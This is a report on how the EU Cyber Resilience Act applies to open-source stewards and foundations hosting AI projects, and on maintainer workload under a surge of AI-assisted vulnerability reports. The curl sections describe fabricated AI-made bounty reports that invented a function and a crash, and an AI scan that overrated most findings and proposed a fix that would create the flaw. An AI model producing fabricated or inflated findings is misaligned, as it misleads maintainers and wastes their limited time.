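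Many projects, however, host and build their code on GitHub instead of their foundation's servers. If an attacker hijacks such a project's GitHub account, Article 24 does not make clear whether the incident affects a system "provided by" the steward. A foundation that pays for the account and controls access to it looks more like the provider than one whose maintainers opened the account themselves.

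**Developers and releases.** The foundation reaches the highest level if it employs developers, coordinates their work, reviews code, manages releases, or handles vulnerability reports and security fixes. It must then report any exploited flaw it learns of in the framework. Hugging Face is a likely example because it now employs the team behind llama.cpp. If Hugging Face counts as the steward of llama.cpp, it would have to report exploited flaws in that program.

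Handling vulnerability reports is enough to put a steward at the highest level, so a foundation that sets up a small security team to help its volunteers also takes on a duty to report exploited flaws. The extra work is modest for a team that already tracks those flaws, but a nervous board might see it as a reason not to create the team.

The same test can also understate a project's resources. If the foundation's staff did no development on vLLM, the foundation could have no duty as steward to report exploited flaws, even if other companies paid dozens of engineers to work on the project.

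### Telling users, and knowing whom to tell

The duty to inform users is less certain at the highest level. Article 24 applies it when a severe incident affects systems that the steward provides, but does not mention it for exploited vulnerabilities. In its March draft, the European Commission still expects stewards with engineering staff to inform users of exploited flaws where appropriate, and OpenSSF follows the Commission. Most projects announce a flaw anyway once they have a fix, so the difference would matter mainly before then, when a public warning helps users protect themselves but also alerts other attackers.

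A steward's deadlines start when it "becomes aware" of the event, which can be hard to pinpoint when its projects govern themselves. A maintainer might read about an attack in a chat channel on Saturday, while the foundation's only security employee first hears of it on Monday. Version 2.0 of the white paper bases its test of awareness on precedents under two other EU laws, the GDPR on personal data and the NIS2 directive on the security of important services. Those precedents come from organisations with employees and managers, so they are a poor guide to whether a volunteer's knowledge counts as the foundation's.

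The steward must also send its report to the right national response team (CSIRT). According to ENISA, this is normally the team in the country where the organisation makes most of its cybersecurity decisions or, if that is unclear, where it has most of its EU employees. An organisation without an EU establishment uses the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, its importer, then its distributor, and finally the country with the most users. A US foundation that gives software away may have no representative, importer or distributor, so it would need to know where its users live, which download counts don't reliably show. If it chooses the wrong team, that team may invalidate the report and the foundation will have to submit it again. Registration is quick, and ENISA advises organisations not to register until they have something to report.

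### When the duties begin

All of Article 24 applies from 11 December 2027, though there has been some confusion about the date. In late August 2026, the Eclipse Foundation told its compliance mailing list, in *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform feedback collection space*, that reporting would become mandatory for both manufacturers and stewards on 11 September.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must start reporting on 11 September 2026, but stewards don't have to start until 11 December 2027. Article 71(2) applies the act as a whole from the later date, with two exceptions: Article 14, which covers reporting, applies from 11 September 2026, and the chapter on the bodies that assess products applies from 11 June 2026. Stewards owe reports only because of Article 24(3), which has no early date. ENISA and OpenSSF both give December 2027 for stewards.

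The later date helps a company less if it is also a manufacturer. For example, if criminals exploit a flaw in code that Ultralytics uses in both its paid and free editions, the company already has to report it because of the paid edition.

ENISA opened the EU's reporting platform on 11 September 2026 without a function for voluntary reports, which it plans to add later. Stewards' policies are supposed to encourage voluntary reports, but the missing function has no legal effect for now because no steward needs a policy until December 2027. If the platform still lacks the function then, stewards will have to send developers to a national response team by another route, which Article 15 allows.

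Volunteers may hesitate to contact a government body about their own software, but under Article 15 a voluntary report cannot create duties for the person who makes it, and the authorities must protect its confidentiality. However, response teams may deal with mandatory reports first.

### What happens if a steward does nothing

Stewards are exempt from administrative fines for any breach of the act, as the European Commission confirms, citing Article 64(10). An authority that finds a breach of Article 24 must instead order the steward to take corrective action. It might tell a foundation to write the policy it lacks, appoint a contact or send an overdue report. The order can only enforce the steward's own duties, which do not include repairing the code. If a flaw in a widely used library remains unfixed, the authority will have to deal with the companies that sell products containing the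 library.

There is a good case for exempting stewards from fines. Many foundations depend on donations and membership fees, so a fine would take money from the people who do the security work. But a steward that ignores an order risks little beyond embarrassment. That risk is probably enough to make a foundation comply if its purpose is to look after its projects. It may not be enough for a company that publishes a library and loses interest while other businesses still rely on it, although such a company can still be fined over products it sells.

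Stewards also may not put the CE mark on the software they support. The mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, and stewards do not have to meet most of them. A company that builds vLLM into a product must therefore check that component without relying on a CE mark. If Ultralytics launches a new paid version in 2028, that version will need the mark, even though a free version with the same files cannot have it.

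### Who counts as a steward

*What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, by the open-source industry association OSADL, names the Eclipse Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. (the German association behind the KDE desktop) as very probable stewards. The main purpose of all three is to support open-source software. OSADL also reads the English definition literally, which would exclude Ultralytics.

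Organisations that help a project occasionally have more reason to be unsure whether they count as stewards, because the Commission did not grant them the exemption the Cybersecurity Coalition wanted. Under Recital 19, hosting a project's source code counts as sustained support, and many universities and companies host code as a favour.

But a steward must also ensure the software's viability, and recital 19 refers to organisations that play "a main role" in this. One test is what would happen if the supporter left. If a university closed a project's website and the developers had a new one running within a week, the university was hardly ensuring the project's viability. A company that lends an inference engine's developers the only expensive chips on which they can test new releases is more likely to be doing so, even if it thinks of the loan as a donation.

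A supporter that misjudges whether it is a steward risks little, because it would probably only be ordered to write a policy. Even so, a cautious legal department might prefer to end the support, which would leave the project worse off. The guidance could have prevented this with a sentence exempting incidental help.

Code-hosting sites may have a great deal of influence over open-source projects without being stewards. GitHub and Hugging Face host source code and manage collaboration platforms, which recital 19 gives as examples of sustained support. They can also steer development by scanning uploaded files for malicious code, refusing a dangerous file format or making maintainers use stronger logins, and any of these may improve security more than a foundation's policy. But recital 20 exempts them because they host other people's software.

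The exemption makes sense for the security policy. A steward supports specific products, whereas a hosting site offers the same service to everyone and could not write a meaningful policy for each of several million repositories. The exemption is harder to defend for severe incidents, because a foundation that runs one small code server must report a break-in, while a site that hosts thousands of projects does not have to under Article 24. The NIS2 directive covers cloud services and may fill part of this gap. The exemption covers only hosting, so a site can still be the steward of software it develops itself.

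Article 24 does not apply to the many projects that have no steward, even if the failure of one would harm many people. Legislators chose this to avoid putting legal duties on private individuals. If the three volunteers moved their library to a foundation that gave it sustained support, the foundation would take on the duties and the volunteers would still have none.

Nobody has to become the steward of an abandoned library. OpenSSF describes a case from the Japanese open-source community in which the company that published a library no longer exists. A supplier passes the library on as sample software to a business that builds it into a product for the EU. That business must check the library and is responsible for its own product. The supplier could become the library's steward by taking over its public development, but it does not have to.

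## What foundations can and cannot do for their projects

The three volunteers could look for a foundation to take in their library, but foundations differ greatly in what they offer. Some run a security team and set rules for releases. Others collect large membership fees from companies and spend them on particular projects, and a few do little more than hold a project's money. A company can also take a project in, as Hugging Face did with llama.cpp.

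### The homes on offer

Most of these organisations are charities or trade associations. A US charity has to serve the public, whereas a trade association may serve the common interests of its members, which are usually companies.

| Home | Legal form | Who decides on releases | How a project gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Software Foundation | US charity with individual members | A committee for each project, by vote | Through a trial period in the Apache Incubator |
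| Linux Foundation | US trade association with company members | Each project's maintainers | By agreement with the foundation or a sub-foundation |
| Eclipse Foundation | Belgian non-profit association | Each project's developers | Through a public proposal and a trial period |
| Python Software Foundation | US charity | Python's core developers | It exists for Python, but holds money for some related projects |
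| NumFOCUS | US charity | Each project's maintainers | By application, for scientific software |
| Open Source Collective | US trade association | Each project's maintainers | By application, for any open-source project |
| Hugging Face | Company | The project's team | The company hires the team |

Developers decide on releases at all of these host organizations, including Hugging Face, where llama.cpp remains community-led. Unlike the others, Hugging Face employs the developers, so it can pay them to work on the project full-time.

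### Apache

The Apache Software Foundation is a charity with a small central security team. Its 1,188 members are individuals elected by existing members for their contributions, and they choose a nine-person board. Companies can sponsor the foundation but cannot become members. According to the foundation's *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026), 10,225 developers have permission to add code to its 302 projects, which made 1,709 releases during the year.

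Each project has its own management and way of working, but all of them handle vulnerability reports through the same process. A security committee of volunteers and one paid administrator sorts the reports and follows each one until the project has dealt with it. The committee received over 41,000 emails in the year. After it removed the spam and grouped the rest, 2,788 conversations remained, 176% more than in the year before. Of these, 456 came from people confused to find the Apache licence on their devices, and another 470 were support questions or complaints about websites. The committee could spare the projects most of this correspondence.

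The remaining 1,862 conversations were reports of possible vulnerabilities. The committee depends on the projects to handle these, because someone who knows the code has to decide whether a report describes a real flaw and then write the fix. At the end of the year, 651 reports were still waiting for that decision, and 230 confirmed flaws were waiting for a fix or a release. Apache also published 336 CVE records, which are entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. Since January 2026 it has received a significant number of reports where people used AI to find the flaw or write the report, and it does not yet know how many describe real flaws.

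Apache does all this on a small budget. It spent $2.51 million in the year, including $1.58 million on staff, and received $3.87 million. Its income was unusually high because the AI company Anthropic gave it $1.5 million. Without that gift, Apache would have spent about $136,000 more than it received.

New projects enter through the Incubator, where experienced members teach them Apache's rules. The Apache Incubator's *Incubator PMC report for August 2026* (2026) lists 24 projects. The rules would not suit every small project. An Apache release needs approval from at least three members of the project's committee, so after their library left the Incubator, the volunteers would need a fourth member to publish an urgent fix while one of them was out of reach.

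### The Linux Foundation and its sub-foundations

The Linux Foundation has about 80 times Apache's income. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) forecast income of $311 million and spending of $285 million for that year. The foundation expected $133 million from memberships and donations, $84 million from project services and $59 million from events. It planned to spend $182 million on project support, $18 million on the projects' infrastructure and $16 million on community tools. It says it also steps in when it sees a problem in a project, for example by fixing a security issue.

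Companies have a matching influence. The annual report lists 18 of the 23 directors under a company's name, including Google, Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of the work takes place in sub-foundations, which have their own members and governing boards. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 247 member organisations by August 2026, eight months after its launch. Nalley (2026) writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that 97 companies joined at the first opportunity. He chairs the foundation's governing board and is a director at Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services.

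This arrangement directs a lot of money to projects that large companies already depend on. It also gives competitors a place none of them owns where they can work together. The three volunteers would probably have to persuade an existing sub-foundation, such as the PyTorch Foundation, that their library matters to its members. Two million downloads a month would help their case, but the companies behind those downloads already get the library for free.

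### Eclipse, Python and the fiscal hosts

The Eclipse Foundation also relies on company members, and its security team helps its projects with vulnerability reports. Because it is established in Belgium, it should find it easier than a US foundation to work out which national response team to contact under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The Python Software Foundation owns the trademarks of Python, the language in which developers write most AI software, and runs the Python Package Index, from which many of them install AI libraries. An elected council of developers directs the language itself. The foundation is probably the steward of Python, but the exemption for hosting sites covers the packages that other people upload to the index. The foundation still has considerable influence over those packages. When the index made two-factor login compulsory in 2024, the rule applied to every maintainer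 who publishes there, including many whose projects belong to no foundation.

Fiscal hosts offer much less technical help. NumFOCUS supports scientific projects such as NumPy and pandas, which many AI libraries depend on, and Open Source Collective holds money for thousands of projects. These hosts receive donations, pay bills and sign contracts for a project, but the maintainers remain fully responsible for the code.

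It is doubtful whether such a host is a steward. OpenSSF's summary of recital 19 does not list holding money as a kind of support, although the recital only gives examples. A fiscal host would let the three volunteers accept a grant and pay one of themselves for a day's work each week, but an authority that wrote to the host about a flaw would reach an accountant rather than someone who works on the code.

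### Where the AI projects went

Since 2025, several of the main AI projects have moved from a university or company to a new home.

| Project | What it does | Came from | Home now | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Serves a model to many users | University of California, Berkeley | PyTorch Foundation | 2025 |
| Ray | Spreads AI work across many machines | Anyscale | PyTorch Foundation | Autumn 2025 |
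| Model Context Protocol | Connects models to tools and data | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 |
| llama.cpp | Runs models on ordinary computers | ggml.ai | Hugging Face | February 2026 |
| Safetensors | Stores model weights safely | Hugging Face | PyTorch Foundation | April 2026 |

Hugging Face took in the llama.cpp team and, less than two months later, gave Safetensors to a neutral body. The two projects have different needs. Safetensors is a file format, which is more useful if rival companies adopt it, and they have less reason to hesitate if a neutral body owns it. llama.cpp is a program that changes every week, so it mainly needs developers with steady pay.

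*Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) shows that the PyTorch Foundation still listed vLLM, Ray and Safetensors among its projects in early December.

There is little public evidence that any of these moves changed how a project handles vulnerabilities. When Safetensors joined, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) emphasised the format's protection against hidden code, which was the same when Hugging Face owned it. According to White's *CTO Keynote*, PyTorch has a security working group, which could give projects common advice. The plans gihyo.jp describes for llama.cpp are quicker support for new models and easier installation for casual users. A team that no longer worries about income may well answer security reports faster, but nobody has published figures on this.

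Moving a project to a foundation can reduce the legal duties attached to it. The PyTorch Foundation (2025) names Anyscale as Ray's original developer. If Anyscale had kept Ray, it would probably have become the project's steward and would have had to report exploited flaws because its engineers write the code. Now the steward is more likely to be the PyTorch Foundation or its parent, which will not have that duty if its own staff do not help develop Ray. Anyscale would still have to report exploited flaws in any product it sells in the EU.

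OpenSSF partly addresses this problem by advising an organisation that stops supporting a project to tell the project and others affected that its role has changed. But the announcement does not transfer the organisation's former duty to anyone else.

### What the foundations built for the Cyber Resilience Act

Foundations have cooperated most visibly on the Cyber Resilience Act. In 2024, seven of them began working together on common guidelines for open source under the act. TechRadar lists them as the Apache, Blender, Eclipse, OpenSSL, PHP, Python and Rust foundations. The work now takes place in the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, which also includes companies.

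The group's white paper on stewards is a good example of its method. Rybczynska writes that the group started with an empty file, went through every article of the act that mentions stewards, and picked out the subjects that needed explaining, such as security policies and contact with national response teams. A task force met every second Thursday, and anyone could propose changes to the draft on GitHub. The paper has no legal force, and authorities may disagree with it. But a small foundation can copy its reasoning instead of paying a lawyer to start from nothing, and an official who has never dealt with a volunteer project can learn from it how one works.

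The Linux Foundation was not one of the seven and works mainly through OpenSSF. *The CRA Readiness Reality* (Liu, 2026) lists two guides for developers, a free online course, and the playbook and one-page summary for stewards. The playbook ends with a checklist that a steward can fill in.

These materials are probably most useful to organisations that already have staff to read them. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which 48% of respondents knew of none of the foundation's work on the act. The survey included only 28 stewards. Half of them named money among the things their projects most needed, and 39% named legal help, but a guide can't provide either.

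### Do foundations make projects safer?

The Linux Foundation's best evidence on this question comes from Lawson's analysis of 12,863 projects on LFX, the foundation's platform for tracking open-source development. Lawson found a rank correlation of 0.57 between the number of organisations that contribute to a project and the project's security score. The scores come from CLOMonitor, a tool that checks whether a project's repository follows good practices.

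A rank correlation compares the order of the projects on two measures. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if one has no tendency to follow the other. A correlation of 0.57 means that, of two projects picked at random, the one with more contributing organisations would have the better score roughly seven times out of ten. The correlation is weaker, at 0.40, for another measure, OpenSSF's Best Practices score.

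Lawson concludes that a company that invests in the projects it depends on is directly investing in its own compliance. Liu makes the same claim and adds that the gain is measurable. The link is plausible because a project with contributors from ten companies has more people to review changes and can survive if one company withdraws. But we can't conclude from a correlation that adding contributors would raise a particular project's score.

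The analysis also does not measure the effect of foundations, because it counts contributing organisations. A project can have dozens of those without a foundation, or belong to a foundation while a single company writes nearly all of its code. The Linux Foundation seems to have the data for a direct comparison, since its LFX Insights service covers more than 1,000 of its own projects and more than 3,000 others, but Lawson does not compare the two groups.

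CLOMonitor's score is based on signs of good practice, such as a published security policy, rather than a count of flaws. A project can have an excellent policy and still have dangerous code. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a sub-foundation of the Linux Foundation, developed the tool, so projects that follow CNCF rules are likely to do well on it, whether or not they have fewer vulnerabilities than other projects.

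Project size may explain part of the link between contributing organisations and security scores, since large projects might attract more companies and also have more people to look after their paperwork. The number of contributing organisations rises with the estimated cost of rewriting the software, with a correlation of 0.52. But if all the correlations cover the same projects, cost cannot explain the whole link. The rank correlation between organisations and security score would still be at least 0.27 after allowing for cost, however closely cost and score are related. Rewriting cost is only a rough measure of a project's importance, because a small, widely used library is cheap to rewrite and may still attract many companies.

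The influence may also run the other way, with good security practices bringing in contributors, because many companies check a project's practices before they let their engineers rely on it. A company choosing between two similar components could reasonably treat a wide range of contributors as a good sign, but it should be less confident that paying an engineer to join a neglected project will make that project safe.

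A better test would compare projects that join a foundation with similar projects that do not, measuring how long each group takes to fix confirmed flaws before and after the move. Ray and Safetensors would be natural cases to include, since both joined recently and have years of public history from before then.

### Hosting without control

Many people in open source would say that such a test expects the wrong thing of foundations, which host communities without directing their code. Apache's president, Ruth Suehle, promises in the foundation's annual report to preserve the projects' autonomy, and Eclipse's complaint about imposed policies rests on the same principle. Foundations have good reasons not to direct projects. Volunteers can leave if a foundation gives them orders, and its staff rarely know the code well enough to give sensible ones. Companies may also prefer a foundation that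 cannot favour a competitor's plans.

The argument is convincing about the code itself. Apache's committee can remind a project that a confirmed flaw has gone unfixed for months, but it cannot make a volunteer fix it. Hugging Face can ask an engineer on the llama.cpp team to drop other work to fix such a flaw. It can also move that engineer to another product, and a foundation offers some protection against that kind of decision. If Hugging Face lost interest, the licence would allow others to continue developing the code, but they would have to find the money and people themselves.

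Foundations have more power over what surrounds the code. They decide which projects may join and who may use a project's name, and they often run the download servers. Apache is testing a platform called Apache Trusted Releases, which checks releases automatically, manages the votes on them and verifies the files. Such checks can catch a missing signature without anyone at the foundation judging the code.

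Lawson's analysis also shows the need for such tools. On average, widely used projects scored 79% for fixing known vulnerabilities, but only 5% for limiting the permissions of their automated build tools and 1% for signing their releases, which lets users confirm that a file came from the project. Individual maintainers seldom get round to limiting permissions or signing releases, whereas a foundation can do much of the work once for hundreds of projects.

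A foundation's control over shared systems also helps it respond to outside attacks. During the year, attackers compromised two widely used tools, the security scanner Trivy and the JavaScript library Axios. Apache's security committee and infrastructure staff responded together and strengthened their protections against similar attacks. Volunteers running a small project on a public hosting site would have had to notice the problem themselves.

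A foundation's last resort is to retire a project. When an Apache project no longer has enough active developers, the foundation moves it to an archive called the Attic, as it did with seven projects during the year. The Attic keeps the code and documentation available, so someone could revive the project later. Until then, any company that still uses the software has to find and fix its flaws alone.

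## How much work maintainers can take on

A foundation can sort a project's mail and sign its releases, but the project's maintainers still have to judge each report and write each fix. How many reports they can handle depends on how many maintainers are active, how many hours they can spare and whether they are paid. There is little recent research on this, and many commonly cited figures date from before AI changed the work.

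### Time, pay and burnout

Commentators often repeat that 60% of open-source maintainers work unpaid. The figure appears in *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*, a blog post about a 2025 report on burnout by Miranda Heath, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, Heath reviewed the academic literature, analysed 57 pieces of community material and spoke to seven developers. The 60% figure cannot come from seven conversations, so it must come from an earlier survey.

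The best evidence on how much work maintainers can take on probably comes from Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to follow security practices and surveyed them every year or two. *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that hundreds answered in late 2022, and almost 60% had quit or considered quitting one of their projects. According to Sonar, which later bought Tidelift, 51% gave loss of interest as a reason, 44% burnout and 38% poor pay, which was up from 32% in the previous survey. More than 400 people answered the next survey in mid-2024, and one of its main findings is the title of Tidelift's *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless*. People chose whether to answer these surveys, and maintainers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

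Heath's study is better evidence of how burnout develops than of how common it is. On the website of Open Source Pledge, the scheme through which the software company Sentry funded her work, she describes a typical case. Users' requests start to feel like demands, the hobby becomes a second job, and companies that rely on the code almost never offer money. Then somebody proposes an AI-written change that they do not understand themselves.

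The surveys from 2026 are small. In January, Lawson surveyed 109 non-commercial developers about the Cyber Resilience Act. 61% did not know whether the act affected them, and 13% believed it applied to their contributions, though most of that 13% are probably mistaken. About 58% planned to carry on as usual. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) draws on yearly surveys of 7 to 14 maintainers after a hackathon for quantum-computing projects. Much of the work those projects proposed was new features and help for users, so maintainers have to handle security reports alongside everything else users want.

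*BurnRiSc* (2026), an early proposal for estimating burnout risk from a project's public activity, attributes the lack of data to how burnout is measured. Researchers can measure it only by asking people, so their samples are limited to the people they can recruit. As a result, nobody knows whether the strain on maintainers rises after a serious flaw becomes public, or falls when a project joins a foundation.

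### How curl lost its bounty

The best record of one project's workload comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who started it almost thirty years ago, publishes figures that few other maintainers share. curl is not an AI project, and it is better funded than most volunteer projects because support contracts pay for Stenberg and some colleagues to work on it full-time.

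In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). One of the seven experienced maintainers on the security team usually replied within an hour. Checking whether the claim was true then took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person. Most reports did not describe a security problem.

curl also paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, and AI made it almost free to try for one. In one fabricated report that Stenberg (2026) dissects in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the function at fault did not exist and the sender had invented the crash. Stenberg tried several remedies, which LWN describes. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day.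 Public shaming worked somewhat better, but the reports kept coming. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had fallen from roughly one in six to one in twenty or thirty when curl closed the programme in January 2026, according to Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*.

The fabricated reports then largely disappeared. By April, about 16% of reports described a real vulnerability, close to the old rate, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that false AI reports have been practically gone since the spring. Ending the bounty probably helped, but AI models also became much better at finding flaws during the same months, and curl's figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

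### Accurate reports in large numbers

The improvement did not reduce the work, because a maintainer can close a false report after refuting it, while a true one needs a severity rating, a patch, a search for the release that introduced the flaw and a public advisory. In May, Stenberg reported in *The pressure* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. He was working about 50 hours a week before the surge, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In October the team received about ten new reports a day for several days running, he wrote in *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*. He announced on his blog that the release that month fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious.

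Some readers advised Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, to ignore anything an AI model had produced. He replied that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent, and that most were accurate. No law obliges curl to fix flaws, but its paying customers have contracts for secure releases. The team also cannot simply dismiss minor flaws, because the rules of the CVE catalogue let a reporter appeal, and another body may then issue the record that curl refused (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

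Anthropic's scan of curl shows what takes up maintainers' time. In late October, curl joined OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's free service that searches open-source code for security flaws. On 5 November, the project received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the team's verdicts.

| Verdict on the 45 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
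| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The model found a real defect in 41 of 45 cases, but it overrated most of them. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have created the flaw it described. Many of the other reports concerned situations that no user had ever encountered. Stenberg adds that curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the count of five a little. If later scans find only such trivial problems, he may reconsider taking part.

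The three volunteers with the model-loading library would struggle with an email like that. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour on a first look at each finding would have cost $128,000 in engineers' time. At that rate, the volunteers, who have twelve hours a week between them, would need nearly two weeks to look at 45 findings, before fixing any of them.

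### Beyond curl

Most projects have seen less of this than curl. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 public bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 projects, nearly all chosen at random from popular ones. Two AI models labelled each report, and reviewers settled disagreements by hand. Reports with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% of the total in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. The true share is probably higher, because these figures miss AI use that reporters hid. The sample also leaves out private reports, which are the kind security researchers usually send.

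Maintainers confirmed reports with visible AI use about as often as other reports from the same project and quarter, but the work involved depended on what the AI had done. Reports without visible AI use took an average of two maintainer actions. When a person hit a bug and used AI to diagnose or describe it, maintainers took 0.46 more actions per report. When AI had discovered the bug, they took 0.93 fewer. Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports received a reply, and 62% had no clear verdict. Maintainers seem to cope with AI-discovered bugs partly by leaving reports unanswered, including some that describe real bugs.

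Proposed code changes (pull requests) show a similar but weaker trend. Afroz and colleagues used activity from 2023 and 2024 to project 2025 activity for 294 widely used projects. Actual pull requests were 6.8% above the projection, or fewer than two extra a week for the average project. Among people who had contributed only once, the share of changes that maintainers accepted was 18% below the projection. The method attributes the whole difference to AI, so it would also count the effects of hiring slumps and anything else that changed in 2025. The number of bug reports and other issues fell, which the researchers did not expect.

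The average also doesn't reflect how tiresome a single bad submission can be. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of projects' rules on AI contributions, quotes the maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, who do not want reviewing to become "babysitting someone's Claude instance". When nobody understands a change, the maintainer has to do the author's thinking as well as review the code.

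### The growing backlog

Lawson reports that published vulnerabilities across 14,204 projects on the Linux Foundation's LFX platform rose by 394% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while high-severity ones rose by 811%. The total increased by 101,489, which implies about 127,000 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2026, or an average of about nine per project.

The same report gives a much smaller increase for NIST, the US agency that runs a national vulnerability database, which received only about a third more submissions in those three months than a year before. The most likely explanation for the difference is that LFX counts one flaw many times, once for each project that contains the affected component. Lawson also mentions that the platform now covers more projects and that AI scanners and CRA audits are uncovering old flaws. The increase of a third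 is probably the better guide to how many more flaws people are finding. The 394% may be closer to the increase in warnings that projects receive, including those that only need to update a component.

Anthropic's records show that repairs lag far behind discovery. Through Project Glasswing, the company uses its Claude Mythos models to search important software for vulnerabilities, and it keeps a public record of those it has reported to maintainers. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to a copy of the record on the mailing list of Openwall, a security project. By 2 November the totals were 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every fix it learned of.

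The security firm VulnCheck counts fewer fixes than Anthropic because it includes only those marked as fixed in the ledger, while Anthropic counts every patch it knows of. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported that VulnCheck had found 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. In an earlier review, VulnCheck pointed out that only about a tenth of 26,153 claimed findings had reached the ledger. Anthropic says the pace is limited because people have to check each finding before it goes out.

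An unfixed entry may be a dangerous bug that has been neglected, a trivial one that the maintainers set aside, or one that was fixed without anyone reporting it back. At curl, most of the scanner's findings were ordinary bugs, so the ledger's 4,866 surely includes many of those. But some maintainers are clearly short of time. According to an excerpt on longform.social, Anthropic has said several maintainers told it they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down so they could design patches.

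### Do AI-written fixes help?

AI that can find thousands of flaws might also repair them, though the measured results so far are modest. Liu and colleagues found 83 proposed fixes that reporters had described as AI-written. Maintainers used 17% of these, compared with 21% of other proposed fixes, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They rejected 54% of the AI-written fixes and 50% of the others, but that difference was not statistically significant.

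Maintainers also rejected 8 of 34 AI-written reproducers (small tests that trigger the bug), or 24%, compared with 5% of the rest. Stenberg has had a better experience with reproducers and considers them one of the real improvements in AI reports. This may be partly because curl receives reports from security researchers who run their tools against the actual program, whereas many people on public bug trackers paste an error message into a chatbot.

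The patches that came with Anthropic's scan of curl were sometimes almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read the long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the reported bugs still had no fix. Even perfect patches would not save much time, because assessing a report takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

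AI models could also help with the assessment, and maintainers have started using them for it. Liu and colleagues found that 0.07% of maintainers' replies involved AI in 2024, and 6.88% did in August 2026. Bots wrote about two-thirds of these replies, and five projects accounted for most of them. The researchers counted replies and actions, not hours, so they can't tell whether the bots saved anyone time.

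The strongest result came from checking bugs before reporting them. The same team used AI to find bugs through fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual input until it fails, and submitted 53 reports to maintainers. Before sending each one, the team used its own time to rerun the test on the latest version and check that it had not misused the software. Maintainers confirmed 37 reports, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. Crashes with a working test are easier to confirm than most bugs, so other kinds of report would not do as well.

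### What AI projects refuse to call a flaw

Maintainers can also limit their work by deciding what counts as a vulnerability. In Liu and colleagues' study, 25% of the AI-involved reports that maintainers rejected described intended behaviour, and 23% concerned something outside the project's scope. AI projects exclude an unusually wide range of behaviour, because much of their software is designed to run whatever the user gives it.

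PyTorch's maintainers warn in their security policy that a model is in effect a program and that users should run untrusted ones in isolation. If someone carelessly loads a malicious model and it takes over their computer, that is therefore the user's responsibility. The maintainers also state that PyTorch's tools for spreading training across machines are for private networks only. They do take responsibility for protections they advertise. PyTorch has a setting that loads only a model's weights and is supposed to block hidden code. When a researcher found a way around it in 2025, the project published a critical advisory and directed users to a corrected version.

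Ollama is a popular program for running models at home. By default it answers only requests from the same computer and asks for no password, but some users open it to the internet. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported six problems, two of which Ollama's maintainers disputed. Those two would let a stranger make an exposed server download a malicious model or send its own models elsewhere. The maintainers advised users to put a filter in front of the server. Their reasoning is understandable, since a password would be a nuisance for someone using the program on one laptop, as its authors intended. But people who expose a server by accident are the least likely to read that advice.

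The dispute over Ray had worse consequences. In 2023 researchers reported that the job interface of a Ray cluster had no login, so anyone who could reach it could submit a program for the cluster's machines to run. Anyscale, which ran the project then, fixed other flaws from the same period but disputed this one. The CVE catalogue lists it as CVE-2023-48022 and notes the objection. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray servers for seven months, stealing passwords and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

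Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run submitted code. A user with a valid login could still run anything, so protection has to come from the network around the cluster, as Anyscale stated in the documentation. Requiring a login might even have encouraged people to put Ray on the open internet. Anyscale could also point out that no maintainer can patch a customer's firewall.

Critics point out that thousands of users exposed their servers, some probably without knowing it, and that a login would have stopped a passing attacker. Oligo also argued that the "disputed" label kept the flaw out of many security scanners, so companies had no warning, and there was no corrected version for them to install. Anyscale was right that a login would not make Ray safe against its own users, but most of the attackers were strangers. The project added an optional login in late 2025.

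The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit, regardless of what the developers intended. A company that sells a product containing Ray could not rely on Anyscale's dispute if criminals broke in through that interface. The Ray project can still describe the interface as a design choice.

### How maintainers respond

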